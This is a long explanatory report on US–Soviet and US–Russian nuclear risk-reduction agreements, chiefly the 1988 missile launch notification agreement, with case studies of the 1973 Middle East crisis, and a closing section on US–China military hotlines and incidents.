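The link stayed open, and operators at both ends tested it every two hours and exchanged messages about maintenance. Sergei Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, confirmed that year that the two sides tested their channels periodically. Both governments also committed to keep using the centers to notify each other of ballistic missile launches.

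New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to respect its main limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump did not accept and called for talks that included China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). Six months later, a source told Карташов that the two governments were not discussing the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

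In November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen for the first formal summit of the three countries' leaders, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes. They agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. They also reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, a sentence from Reagan and Gorbachev's Geneva statement. However, the centers came from the separate 1985 instruction to experts, not from that sentence.

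The expiry of New START did not end the 1987 agreement, which has no time limit and requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal. Neither government seems to have given notice, so the link is probably still working, although the most recent detailed public account of its operation, by Gottemoeller and Zhukov, dates from October 2023.

Traffic between the two centers must now be much lighter. In 2022 they exchanged more than 2,000 messages under New START. Two older treaties on underground nuclear explosions accounted for 16 messages a year, and the INF Treaty for only two in 2019, the year it ended. The operators in Washington and Moscow may now have little to send each other except test messages, launch notices and the occasional notice of an exercise.

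## Why were missile launch notices agreed separately in 1988, and do they still work?

The launch notification agreement of 31 May 1988 began as a clause in the draft of START, a much larger treaty to cut strategic weapons. The two governments signed the clause separately because they already agreed on almost all of its wording, while START was still three years from completion. START and its successor have since expired. The notices apparently continue, although most of the evidence comes from officials' statements.

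### Launches that the earlier rules missed

Before 1988, either government could test many long-range missiles without telling the other. The 1971 agreement required notice only of launches that would go beyond national territory towards the other country. The Incidents at Sea Agreement required a public warning if a missile would endanger ships or aircraft on the high seas. But, as the U.S. Department of State points out, such a warning only marks an area to avoid and need not identify the hazard.

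SALT II would have gone further by requiring notice of any launch of several ICBMs at once, and of any single ICBM planned to fly beyond national territory. The negotiators probably included multiple launches because they look more like an attack. But the treaty exempted single ICBMs that stayed within national territory, such as those the Soviet Union fired at Kamchatka, and had no rule for SLBMs. President Carter withdrew the treaty from Senate consideration after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

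| Planned launch | 1971 agreement | 1972 naval agreement | SALT II (never in force) | 1988 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ICBM, within national territory | No | No | No | Yes |
| Several ICBMs, within national territory | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| ICBM beyond national territory, towards the other country | Yes | Hazard warning if it comes down at sea | Yes | Yes |
| ICBM beyond national territory, in another direction | No | Hazard warning if it comes down at sea | Yes | Yes |
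| SLBM fired at sea | Only if it flies towards the other country | Hazard warning | No | Yes |

The SLBM gap was probably the most dangerous, because these missiles can arrive soonest.

### From Reagan's proposal to the START draft

In a speech in Berlin in June 1982, President Reagan promised to send Moscow proposals that included launch notices. According to *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), he announced on 22 November that he had sent the Soviet leaders a package of measures. One was advance notice of all test launches of ICBMs, SLBMs and land-based intermediate-range missiles, whatever their direction. Talks began in Geneva two days later.

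The Soviet Union refused to consider such measures separately from a final arms treaty, much as it had first offered the Hotline only as part of a disarmament plan. At the end of 1983, during the dispute over new American missiles in Europe, it also refused to set a date for more START talks.

The talks resumed in 1985. Both delegations eventually proposed notice of all ICBM and SLBM launches, and they put very similar wording into the joint draft of START.

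At the foreign ministers' meeting in Geneva in mid-May 1988, the United States proposed taking the provision out of START and signing it at once. The American START negotiator then gave his Soviet counterpart a draft. According to a White House statement published by the Reagan Library (1988), the Soviets accepted the proposal on Sunday 29 May and offered a very similar draft. The negotiators then finished the text, and Shultz and Shevardnadze signed it on Tuesday 31 May. Alberque and colleagues write that the two sides had agreed on the separation by mid-May, but the White House statement is probably more reliable because it was issued on the day of the signing.

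### Why the clause didn't have to wait

The two countries could agree on launch notices separately because the notices needed only a reliable channel, which the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers had provided since opening two months before the summit. By contrast, many clauses of an arms treaty are useless without the others. A limit on warheads, for example, needs rules for counting them and a way to check the count.

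The notices also had little value as a bargaining chip, because each government wanted to receive them and lost almost nothing by sending them. But this was equally true in 1982, when Moscow insisted on a complete treaty. Similar drafts and an open channel made a quick signature possible, but they don't fully explain why Moscow changed its mind. Gorbachev's general shift in policy probably helped. The summit probably did too, since both leaders would want something to sign there and START was not ready.

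The Americans also had a good reason not to wait for START. The SALT II notice rule had failed because the treaty containing it failed. START was signed in July 1991 and entered into force in December 1994, so the separate agreement introduced the duty to give notice six and a half years earlier.

The separation mattered again when START ended in December 2009. The treaty had required each side to give more details of its test flights, such as the radio frequencies on which a missile would broadcast its performance data, and those rules lapsed with it. The basic launch notice remained in force because it was in a separate agreement of unlimited duration.

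In September 1989, the two governments took another provision out of the START talks and signed it as a separate agreement on major strategic exercises. Each side must give at least 14 days' notice of one such exercise involving heavy bombers each year.

Signing the easy parts first leaves negotiators with only the hard parts and fewer successes to keep them going. This evidently did not stop START. It is a more serious worry when one side wants the easy part much more than the other, because that side has less reason to keep negotiating after getting what it wanted.

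### What a notice contains

The launching government must send the planned date, launch area and impact area through the risk reduction centers at least 24 hours ahead.

The notice for a launch from land gives the area from which the missile will take off. The notice for a launch from a submarine need only name a sea or bay, or a quadrant covering about a quarter of an ocean, because a more precise position would help the other navy find the submarine.

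The notice must identify the impact area by the geographic coordinates of its boundary points or of the center of a circle with a stated radius. The notifying government chooses the area's size. The notice does not have to give the type of missile, the hour of launch or the purpose.

A notice is valid for four days, counting from the launch date it gives. If the government postpones the launch within those four days or cancels it, it does not have to send another message. This avoids many messages about bad weather and technical delays, but when no launch happens on the stated date, the receiving side can't tell whether it has been postponed or cancelled.

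The agreement covers "any launch", with no exception for war, so read literally it requires a day's notice of a nuclear attack. Nobody would expect an attacker to comply. The agreement is useful only because both governments also launch missiles for other reasons.

### One launch, step by step

Russia tested its new Sarmat ICBM on 12 May 2026. The missile took off at 11:15 a.m. Moscow time, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Slates Sarmat ICBM Deployment for Late 2026* (2026). Space War reported that the Kremlin said it had notified the United States. The message is confidential, so the times below come from the agreement's rules.

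If the notice gave 12 May as the launch date, the Russian center had to send it by 11:15 a.m. on 11 May, which was 4:15 a.m. in Washington. This is one reason the American center needs staff at night to translate such messages and pass them to the military officers who watch for missile launches.

The notice would then have been valid from 12 to 15 May, counting the planned launch date as the first day. If a technical fault had delayed the launch until 14 May, Russia would not have needed to send a second notice. Russia could also have sent a notice on 8 May giving 9 May as the launch date, then launched on 12 May, the fourth and last day the notice was valid.

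American warning satellites could detect the heat of a missile's engines at launch, and officers could then compare the place and direction of the launch with the areas in the notice. A single missile flying from the stated launch area towards the stated impact area would almost certainly be the announced test. A missile from somewhere else, or several missiles when the notice covered one, would need another explanation.

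### Why a missing notice is easy to detect

The launching government has almost no room for judgment about whether it must send a notice. The other government can detect the launch with its own satellites and radars and check whether it received a notice. If it didn't, it knows almost at once that the launching government has broken the agreement.

Moscow could dismiss its 1983 false alarm without Washington knowing about it, but it had to expect that Washington would detect an ICBM fired across Siberia.

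The launching government also has a selfish reason to send the notice. If the other side mistakes a test for an attack, it may strike the launching country. This incentive does not depend on trust or good relations, which probably helps explain why the notices have lasted.

But the other side learns that a notice is missing only after the missile has taken off, which is when the notice would have been most useful. It also needs working satellites and radars to detect the launch, and the people reading them need to have seen any notice that was sent.

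### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

The Norwegian research rocket caused alarm because this last step failed and the notice got no further than the Russian Foreign Ministry. Norwegian and American scientists launched the rocket on 25 January 1995 from Andøya, on Norway's northern coast, to study the northern lights. Russian officers mistook it for an attack with American SLBMs, according to Alberque and colleagues.

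The 1988 agreement did not cover Norway's launch, because the rocket was neither an ICBM nor an SLBM. Norway had sent its notice weeks ahead, so a 24-hour deadline would have made no difference.

The incident revealed a problem that better compliance with the 1988 agreement could not fix. An American or Russian officer may see a rocket that belongs to a third country, and neither government can give notice of a launch it doesn't know about. It would help if the officer could ask what the other side's sensors had detected.

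### The joint center that never opened

Clinton and Yeltsin took up this idea in a joint statement in September 1998, committing their governments to share continuous information on missile and space launches that their warning systems detected. On 4 June 2000, Clinton and Putin signed a memorandum to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where sixteen Americans and nineteen Russians were to work together around the clock. This was close to the joint staffing that Nunn and Warner's working group had wanted in 1983.

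The center was to start with data on American and Russian ICBMs and SLBMs and later add shorter-range missiles and some launches by other countries. Its reports would have included the time and direction of each launch and the general class of missile. If the center had existed in 1995, American officers could have told their Russian colleagues in the same room that the rocket was not an American missile. The Russians might not have believed them, but they could have compared the two sets of data.

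In December 2000, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and Russian foreign minister Igor Ivanov signed a second memorandum, on launch notifications. It covered more than the 1988 agreement, adding shorter-range ballistic missiles and rockets that launch satellites. A government would give notice between 24 hours and 30 days before a four-day launch window opened, and report again within 48 hours after the launch.

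Neither plan took effect. The Bush administration, which took office in January 2001, gave missile defense a higher priority. The two governments also disagreed over funding, taxes and legal liability for the center. Russia refused to implement the December memorandum as long as the United States and NATO went ahead with missile defenses in Europe. In April 2008, Bush told Putin he worried that test launches could be misunderstood and start a nuclear war, but Alberque and colleagues found no evidence that they reached an agreement. Talks under President Obama also failed, and the governments dropped the effort after Russia violated the INF Treaty.

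Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements tend to last, while broad and intrusive ones often fail. The agreements of 1988 and 2000 fit this pattern. The center agreed in 2000 needed a building, money and American staff in Moscow, whereas the 1988 notices used offices that were already open. But the later plans also stalled because Russia tied progress on notices to a dispute over missile defense. In 1988, Moscow had stopped insisting on such links. A modest plan might also have failed in 2001 if either government had tied it to missile defense.

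### Voluntary notices that stopped

In 2008, Russia stopped sending launch notices under the Hague Code of Conduct, but this did not breach the 1988 agreement, which is separate. The code, a non-binding arrangement from 2002, asks participating countries to notify each other of ballistic missile and space launches. Russia had begun sending these notices in 2004 and stopped, complaining that the United States and others were not doing the same. The United States agreed in May 2010 to start giving notice of most of its launches, and diplomats expected Russia to resume, The Moscow Times reported that month.

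The legally binding form of the 1988 agreement may have helped keep Russia sending notices under it, but reciprocity could explain this just as well. The United States was also sending its own notices under the 1988 agreement, but not under the Code.

### The notices since 2023

The agreement faced a harder test when Russia suspended New START in February 2023. A month later, Ryabkov said that Russia had stopped all information exchange under New START but would continue to carry out the 1988 agreement, according to Interfax's *Russian-U.S. Launch Notification Agreement of 1988 still valid*. He would not say whether it covered every missile test that New START had required Russia to announce, according to ClickOrlando's *Russia to keep missile test notices under Cold War era deal* (2023). In June, after Washington cut back its own New START messages, TASS reported Ryabkov as saying that both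 countries would keep sending the 1988 notices, and that the American intention to do so was there "at least, in words".

In November 2024, Russia fired its new Oreshnik missile at a target in Ukraine. Ryabkov said Moscow had notified Washington "shortly before" the launch under the earlier agreement, according to TASS's *Russia expects US to continue warning about ballistic missile launches as well*. The 1988 agreement requires 24 hours' notice, but it probably did not apply to this launch because the Oreshnik is an intermediate-range missile. Moscow seems to have given notice anyway so that American officers would not mistake an attack on Ukraine for something worse.

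Reagan's 1982 proposal for launch notices included land-based intermediate-range missiles, but the 1988 agreement left them out. This hardly mattered while the INF Treaty banned these missiles. The treaty ended in 2019, so the United States and Russia can now have them again, and no agreement between the two countries clearly requires notice of every launch of these missiles.

The notices continued after New START expired in February 2026. The United States tested a Minuteman III ICBM from California on 3 March, and Ryabkov said that Washington had notified Moscow, according to C4 Defence (2026). B92's *Moscow admits* (2026) reported that he also said the 1988 agreement "is working". His statement is fairly good evidence of the American notice because Russia was the recipient. The public evidence of notice for the Sarmat test in May is weaker because the claim came from Russia, which sent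 the notice.

In May 2026, Alberque and colleagues knew of no reported disruption since the agreement took effect. They acknowledge that most compliance information is confidential, and their inference that both sides still comply rests partly on the absence of accusations. That inference is stronger here than for accident reports, because each government can see the other's launches and would know if a notice was missing. Relations have also been bad enough that neither had much reason to stay quiet about a clear violation. But a late or vague notice might never become public.

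On 11 August 2026, the United States and 40 other countries called on all states that launch ICBMs, SLBMs or space rockets to give at least 24 hours' notice. In the text, published as Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), they also asked for the general class of missile, which the 1988 agreement does not require. A month earlier, China had tested an SLBM over the Pacific after notifying several countries, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026). According to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026), the Russian Foreign Ministry criticized the call as legally unsound, but said that Russia already exchanges such notices with the United States and that the demand was meant for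 countries without a similar arrangement.

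## Did political understandings produce these obligations, or did something else?

Only the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers came about in roughly this way, with leaders first reaching an informal understanding and diplomats later turning it into law. In the other four agreements, both governments already wanted much the same thing, and they signed once a crisis, a summit or a change in Soviet policy had made them willing to settle for a small deal.

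### The five cases compared

| Agreement | Event behind it | Informal stage | Negotiating forum | First official proposal to signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | The Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | No joint statement; each side had put better communications in its own disarmament plan | Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee, Geneva | 6 months (December 1962 to June 1963) |
| Accidents Measures Agreement | No single event; a general worry about accidental war | Early discussions between the SALT delegations | A SALT working group | 17 months (April 1970 to September 1971) |
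| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Years of harassment and collisions | A provisional understanding between the heads of delegation, October 1971 | Talks led largely by naval officers, in Moscow and Washington | About 50 months (spring 1968 to May 1972) |
| NRRCs | No single event; senators' concern about managing crises | The Geneva summit statement of 1985, then Reykjavik in 1986 | Expert talks in Geneva | 22 months (November 1985 to September 1987) |
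| Launch notification agreement | No single event | Very similar wording in the draft of START | START talks, then the foreign ministers | Almost 6 years (June 1982 to May 1988) |

The times in the last column depend on the starting point chosen. The count for the risk reduction centers starts at the Geneva statement, when both leaders had already endorsed a study. For the other four, it starts when one government made an offer that the other had not accepted. Counting from the senators' amendment of 1982, the centers took about five years, not much less than the launch notices took. The figures therefore don't show that a political understanding speeds up an agreement.

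In three of the cases, the two governments spent more time waiting than drafting. The Hotline agreement took six months, almost four of which passed before Moscow accepted the American offer. Moscow took more than two and a half years to accept talks on incidents at sea. It refused for years to separate launch notices from a larger treaty, then agreed about two weeks after the United States proposed doing so in May 1988. The main question is therefore why Moscow became willing when it did.

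### Five possible explanations

| Explanation | What one would expect to find | Best case | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A political understanding came first | A joint statement before formal talks, and a final text that develops it | NRRCs | Hotline |
| A crisis frightened both sides | Quick talks on whatever went wrong, and a new position from a side that had refused | Hotline | Launch notices |
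| Both sides already had the same interest | Similar proposals from both, and little dispute over the main duty | Launch notices | NRRCs, which the Pentagon opposed in 1983 |
| Leaders wanted something to sign at a summit | Signature at a summit, with concessions shortly before | Incidents at Sea and launch notices | Hotline |
| Specialists or legislators did the work | Main ideas and wording that come from people below the top leadership | NRRCs and Incidents at Sea | Launch notices, which a president proposed in public |

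More than one of these explanations can be true. A shared interest can explain why two rivals agreed on a subject at all. But such an interest can last for years without producing an agreement, so something else has to explain when they agreed.

The Cuban Missile Crisis seems to have mattered most for the Hotline, which Moscow had refused to separate from its disarmament plan until the crisis was over. If a political understanding had come first, there should be a joint statement from the months between the crisis and the Hotline agreement, and there isn't one. But both governments had already wanted better communications, so the crisis probably just made an existing interest urgent.

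No comparable crisis prompted the Accidents Measures Agreement, and specialists at the SALT talks did most of the work of negotiating it. The governments signed it less than two weeks before they announced Nixon's visit to Moscow, so preparations for the summit may have helped a little. The legal agreement also shaped a later political commitment. On 21 June 1973, Nixon and Brezhnev signed political principles for the next arms talks (copy in the collection of the Aerospace Corporation, 1973). In the seventh principle, they promised to keep taking measures against accidental use of nuclear weapons "in accordance with the Agreement of September 30, 1971".

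The United States offered talks on incidents at sea in 1968, and Moscow had accepted by October 1971. Accounts of the Incidents at Sea Agreement often start with the collisions. The encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* mentions two serious ones, in April 1970 and October 1971, after which "it was obvious something had to be done". A speaker at a 1996 ceremony, in the Naval History and Heritage Command's record, attributed the agreement to a "cold-eyed assessment" by both sides that an incident could start a much larger war. That danger explains why they wanted rules, but it already existed in 1968, when Moscow did not respond. The growth of the Soviet fleet and its inexperienced captains better explain why Moscow later agreed to talk, and the approaching summit better explains the final compromise. The heads of delegation reached a provisional understanding in October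 1971, but this was a step within the talks and did not cause them.

The risk reduction centers closely fit the explanation that political understandings produced the obligations. The leaders made a joint statement, experts studied the idea, and the leaders then approved formal talks. Even in this case, the idea itself came from senators and former officials.

The wording of the 1988 agreement on missile launch notices came from the unfinished START treaty, so even the informal stage was legal drafting. A shared interest explains the agreement's content, but Gorbachev's change of policy and the 1988 summit better explain its timing.

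In all five cases, one side or both also gave up something larger, such as a disarmament plan, a clause on third countries, a fixed distance between ships, joint staffing or a link to START. In each case, the part that remained was useful without the part they dropped, so this pattern may not be trivial, even though any compromise involves giving something up.

### The Basic Principles of 1972

Nixon and Brezhnev signed two much broader texts during the same period. The first was the Basic Principles of Relations, a twelve-point declaration signed in Moscow on 29 May 1972. It came four days after the Incidents at Sea Agreement, so it can't have led to that agreement, although both came out of the same improvement in relations.

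In the second point of the *Basic Principles of Relations* (1972; full text in "The World and Japan" Database), the United States and the Soviet Union promised to "do their utmost to avoid military confrontations" and always to exercise restraint. They also recognized that efforts to gain "unilateral advantage at the expense of the other" were inconsistent with these aims. The declaration doesn't define restraint or advantage, or require either government to send any message.

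The 1972 Basic Principles of Relations is best read as a political understanding, because phrases such as "attach major importance" and "intend" describe attitudes and plans. Its legal status was somewhat unclear, however. The American Society of International Law published it among treaties and agreements, as the *U.S.-U.S.S.R. Agreement on Basic Principles of Relations* (1972), and *Arbatov on Soviet-American Relations*, a Soviet commentary, treated it as a statement of international legal principles. According to American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy*, the Soviet Union drafted the declaration and the United States accepted it without significant changes. The same account criticizes it for obscuring the conflicting interests at the heart of the rivalry.

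If political understandings tend to become law, the 1972 Basic Principles of Relations should have done so. In the fourth point, the two countries said they intended to "widen the juridical basis of their mutual relations", and in the sixth they promised to conclude concrete arms agreements whenever possible.

### The Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War

A binding text followed on 22 June 1973, when Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War in Washington. It entered into force on signature and has no time limit. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement on the prevention of nuclear war* (1974) records that the United States registered it with the UN in February 1974.

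The 1973 agreement's preamble refers to the Basic Principles, and Article I reuses some of their wording. In 1972 the two countries attached "major importance" to preventing situations that could cause "a dangerous exacerbation of their relations". In 1973 they agreed to "act in such a manner as to prevent" those situations (Federation of American Scientists, 1973). The later wording is stronger but no clearer about what either government has to do.

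The 1973 Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War is the most literal example of a political understanding becoming law, but it didn't originate in that understanding. Moscow gave Kissinger a draft treaty on nuclear weapons on 12 May 1972, more than two weeks before the Basic Principles. Kissinger saw the early Soviet proposal as an attempt to lure the United States into renouncing the weapons on which its allies' defense depended. Over the following year, the negotiators produced a much milder text. Brezhnev also wanted the agreement for the June 1973 summit. An *Editorial Note* by the State Department's Office of the Historian records that in March the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, named the nuclear treaty and the Middle East as Brezhnev's highest priorities for the meeting.

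Article IV contains the most definite duty, which is triggered by events. The two countries "shall immediately enter into urgent consultations" if relations between them, or between either of them and other countries, "appear to involve the risk of a nuclear conflict". The duty also applies if a dispute between other countries appears to threaten a nuclear war that would involve the United States or the Soviet Union. But the article does not specify who decides whether such a risk appears to exist, which officials should talk, or which channel they should use. It also does not forbid a government from putting its forces on alert before it consults.

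American officials played the agreement down from the start. The journalist Robert Kleiman reported that Kissinger first implied the agreement was "non-binding", then tried to explain this away, presumably after Soviet complaints. Kleiman also quoted Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that it "does not mean a hell of a lot".

### Both texts in the October 1973 war

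Brezhnev warned Nixon of the next crisis the day after the signing. On 23 June 1973, he kept Nixon up late in California to argue that war might break out in the Middle East unless the two powers encouraged negotiations. *The October War and U.S. Policy* (Burr 2003), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, reports that Nixon agreed the matter was urgent but didn't want to decide anything that evening, and that Kissinger complained privately that the Soviets had raised it without notice.

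Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Kissinger told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that Moscow must have known beforehand because it had evacuated Soviet families from both countries. He said it should have told Nixon in confidence. Dobrynin rejected the accusation in *From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin* (1973). Neither text clearly settled who was right. The Basic Principles required both governments to prevent dangerous situations, but did not require them to share what they knew about an ally's plans.

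A ceasefire that Kissinger had negotiated in Moscow took effect on 22 October, but the fighting resumed and Israeli forces moved to encircle Egypt's Third Army. The Hotline worked quickly. Brezhnev's protest arrived at 12:36 p.m. Washington time on 23 October, according to a note on *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (Brezhnev, 1973). Nixon answered 34 minutes later.

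The most dangerous message came through the embassy the next night. At about 10 p.m., Dobrynin telephoned Kissinger and dictated a letter from Brezhnev proposing that both countries send troops to Egypt to enforce the ceasefire. Brezhnev wrote that if Washington refused, Moscow would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally" (*Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, 1973). He justified the proposal by citing "an understanding with you which we value highly" to act jointly. Victor Israelyan, a former Soviet official whom Burr cites, later recalled that Brezhnev had himself added the sentence about unilateral steps, and that nobody in the Soviet leadership intended to send troops.

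At 11:41 p.m., less than two hours after the call, Moorer ordered American forces worldwide to DEFCON III, a higher state of alert that included nuclear-armed units. A reply in Nixon's name reached the Soviet embassy at 5:40 a.m., though he had not seen it. Its drafters argued that unilateral Soviet action would violate the Basic Principles and Article II of the 1973 agreement, which dealt with refraining from force. They did not quote the line about unilateral advantage. Burr points out that neither government was following that principle.

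Dobrynin heard about the alert on the radio. In a message to Moscow, he suggested using Article IV to ask Nixon the reasons for it. He also wanted to make the request public, to counter the White House's claim that American firmness had stopped a Soviet intervention. Brezhnev seems not to have taken this advice in his reply that day, which Dobrynin copied into his journal. The reply offers cooperation on observers but does not mention the alert or Article IV.

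Brezhnev brought up the alert over the Hotline on 26 October. Nixon explained it early the next morning, more than two days after Moorer's order, in *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*. He quoted Brezhnev's sentence about unilateral steps and wrote that "these are serious words". Kissinger had spoken to Dobrynin by telephone on the 25th, but according to Burr, he misleadingly attributed the alert largely to domestic considerations.

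Neither text appears to have restrained anyone that night. Officials in both capitals used them mainly to support their own case. Article IV, if it applied, called for immediate consultation, but the United States raised its alert level before it replied to Brezhnev. The article is vague enough for American officials to answer that the two governments had been exchanging messages throughout the crisis and that Brezhnev's letter demanded quick action.

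Consulting Moscow before the alert might have helped. According to a Russia Matters summary of his article, the historian Sergey Radchenko concludes from newly declassified documents that the confrontation was a case of bad crisis management, not a Soviet attempt to undermine American influence. On 30 October, according to Dobrynin, Kissinger said he blamed himself for not realizing at once that Brezhnev's harsh tone was apparently aimed more at Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, than at Nixon. An hour of questions might have revealed this, though Moscow might not have admitted it.

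Burr credits détente, the improvement in relations in those years, with preventing a serious clash. Kissinger took a similar view on 23 October, the day before the alert, telling his staff that without the close relationship with Moscow the war "could have easily escalated". The two texts may have contributed to that relationship, but so did the arms agreements, trade and frequent private contact. The governments nevertheless continued to endorse both texts, again noting their "fundamental importance" in a 1974 communiqué in the American Presidency Project's collection.

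### Narrow content or legal form?

The Basic Principles and the 1973 agreement were both broad, but the first was a political understanding and the second was binding. They did about equally little in October 1973, which suggests that making a vague promise binding doesn't help much. The five risk reduction agreements are also binding, but most of their duties are narrow enough for an officer to carry out or for the other side to check.

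During the same war, the two fleets in the eastern Mediterranean avoided a clash while the Incidents at Sea Agreement was in force, but this doesn't show that the agreement's rules prevented one. Goldstein and Zhukov, in *A Tale of Two Fleets*, found Russian sources suggesting that the naval confrontation was more dangerous than most people had realized. Even good rules for captains wouldn't have stopped either government from ordering an attack.

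Later cases also suggest that narrow content helps arrangements last, though not always. In 2015, when relations were already bad over Ukraine, the two militaries agreed on a memorandum for flights over Syria. It set out procedures for air crews, a backup link on the ground and a working group. It may not be legally binding, but Russia Matters listed it as still in force in January 2020. By then the governments had suspended a broad working group on arms control and international security, but they had also suspended one on cyber security whose tasks included exchanging practical technical information. Pilots flying in the same airspace had an immediate reason to keep talking, which may have mattered more than how technical the subject was.

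Whether an agreement is legally binding could still matter once a duty is clear. Russia stopped sending launch notices under the non-binding Hague Code but kept sending similar ones under the binding 1988 agreement. Because the notices were similar, the narrowness of the duty cannot explain the difference, though reciprocity might.

Captain Edward Melanson, who served on American delegations to the naval reviews, told Winkler that the Americans saw the Incidents at Sea Agreement as technical, while the Soviet Navy saw it "more in a political context". If so, Soviet officers may have kept to the rules partly for the sake of the relationship with the United States. Removing all the politics from a narrow agreement might therefore make one side less willing to keep it.

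There is also a good argument for broad texts. Negotiators can't list every dangerous event in advance, and a general duty to consult at least applies to the ones they miss. None of the narrow agreements required the United States to explain its alert in 1973, because none covered alerts. Article IV was broad enough for Dobrynin to think of using it within hours. A general duty would probably work better with a named office, a channel and a time limit, all of which Article IV lacks.

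### The limits of the evidence

Five successful agreements are a poor sample for judging what causes success, because many other proposals failed, including narrow ones such as the joint data exchange center. Another Office of the Historian editorial note describes Brezhnev's idea of a treaty under which each country would help the other if a third attacked it with nuclear weapons. Nixon called the idea interesting and Brezhnev discussed it further with Kissinger, but nothing came of it. Nobody has a full list of such ideas, so the share of political understandings that became binding agreements is unknown.

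The Soviet side of the record is also thin. Dobrynin's journals are available for the 1973 war, and the National Security Archive has published selections from an American–Russian collection of records of his meetings with Kissinger. But most of the evidence on why Moscow accepted the five agreements comes from Americans guessing at Soviet motives. Even the record of the 1973 war has gaps. Burr noted in 2003 that most transcripts from the American crisis committee were still secret, and Quandt (2023), who worked on the Middle East at the White House during the war, finds the Arab records much less complete than the American and Israeli ones.

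We also cannot test what would have happened without the Cuban missile crisis or the Geneva statement. Moscow might have accepted the Hotline a year later without a crisis. The most useful new evidence would be Soviet files from April 1963, November 1970 and May 1988, when Moscow changed its answer. They might show whether officials had come to want the measures more or had only stopped expecting something larger in return.

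## What crisis channels do the United States and China have, and what have they agreed on AI?

The United States and China have a telephone line between their presidents, another between their defense ministries, and several arrangements for encounters at sea and in the air. Beijing has repeatedly declined to use them when Washington most wanted to talk. On AI, the two governments have reached only political understandings. The most specific is a September 2026 commitment to set up an AI incident channel, but they have not said publicly what counts as an incident or who would answer a message.

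### The military channels

| Arrangement | Date | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' hotline | April 1998 | A secure telephone line between the two presidents | Neither has to take a call |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | January 1998 | Regular talks between officers on safety at sea and in the air | It contains no rules of conduct |
| Defense Telephone Link | February 2008 | A secure line between the two defense ministries | Either side can decline a call |
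| Memorandum on notification of major military activities | November 2014 | Notices about defense policy, observers at exercises and, from 2015, a procedure for crisis calls | It has no rule on missile launches |
| Memorandum on rules of behavior | November 2014 | Rules for ships that meet and, from 2015, for aircraft | Lawyers generally treat it as non-binding |

The leaders' hotline carried voice from the start, unlike the text link between Washington and Moscow. Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin first used it in May 1998, after India tested nuclear weapons. A year later, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government called the bombing a mistake. Clinton tried to call Jiang to apologize, but Jiang did not speak to him for about a week.

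Like the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, the 1998 maritime agreement provides for regular meetings between officers. But it contains no rules of conduct for captains or pilots, so for sixteen years the officers had no agreed bilateral rules to apply when they discussed an incident.

The 2014 memoranda partly filled this gap. Xi Jinping had suggested both to Barack Obama in 2013, so China has not always resisted such rules. The memoranda also followed some close calls, including one in August 2014, when a Chinese fighter flew within about ten meters of an American patrol plane east of Hainan, an island off China's southern coast, and did a roll above it.

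### The collision of April 2001

On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 110 kilometers from Hainan. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The damaged EP-3 landed without permission at a Chinese air base on the island, and China held its 24 crew members for eleven days.

The United States said Wang had flown dangerously close, and noted that it had complained about such flying the previous December. China said the American plane had suddenly veered into the fighter.

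The two governments settled the matter through the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, rather than over the presidents' hotline. Prueher could not reach senior Chinese officials for hours, even though he was a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific. Chinese leaders probably wanted to hear from their own military and agree on a position before anyone spoke to the Americans. Prueher then negotiated a letter with the Foreign Ministry in which the United States said it was "very sorry" for Wang's death and for landing without clearance. The wording allowed Beijing to call the letter an apology and Washington to deny that it was one.

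A faster telephone call might have calmed both sides, but it would not have resolved the dispute. Both governments soon knew that two aircraft had collided, where the EP-3 was and that its crew had survived. They disagreed over who was to blame and whether the Americans should have been flying there. The US–Soviet channels were mostly meant instead for cases where one government knew what had happened and the other had to guess.

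The maritime agreement was already three years old. Officers held a special meeting under it in Guam that September, but China continued to object to the flights themselves.

### The declined call of February 2023

On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina after it had crossed the United States. The US government said the balloon was used for spying, while the Chinese government said it was a civilian airship, used mainly for weather research, and that the wind had blown it off course.

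U.S. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, over a secure line. Beijing refused the call, though many accounts describe it as unanswered. Five days later, the Chinese defense ministry said it had refused because the American use of force had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation.

The balloon was already in the sea when Wei refused to talk, so a conversation could not have prevented anything. His refusal still matters because it shows that Beijing treats talks between defense chiefs partly as a reward for good relations. Washington most wants to talk when relations are at their worst. The two countries' defense chiefs did not have another substantive conversation until April 2024.

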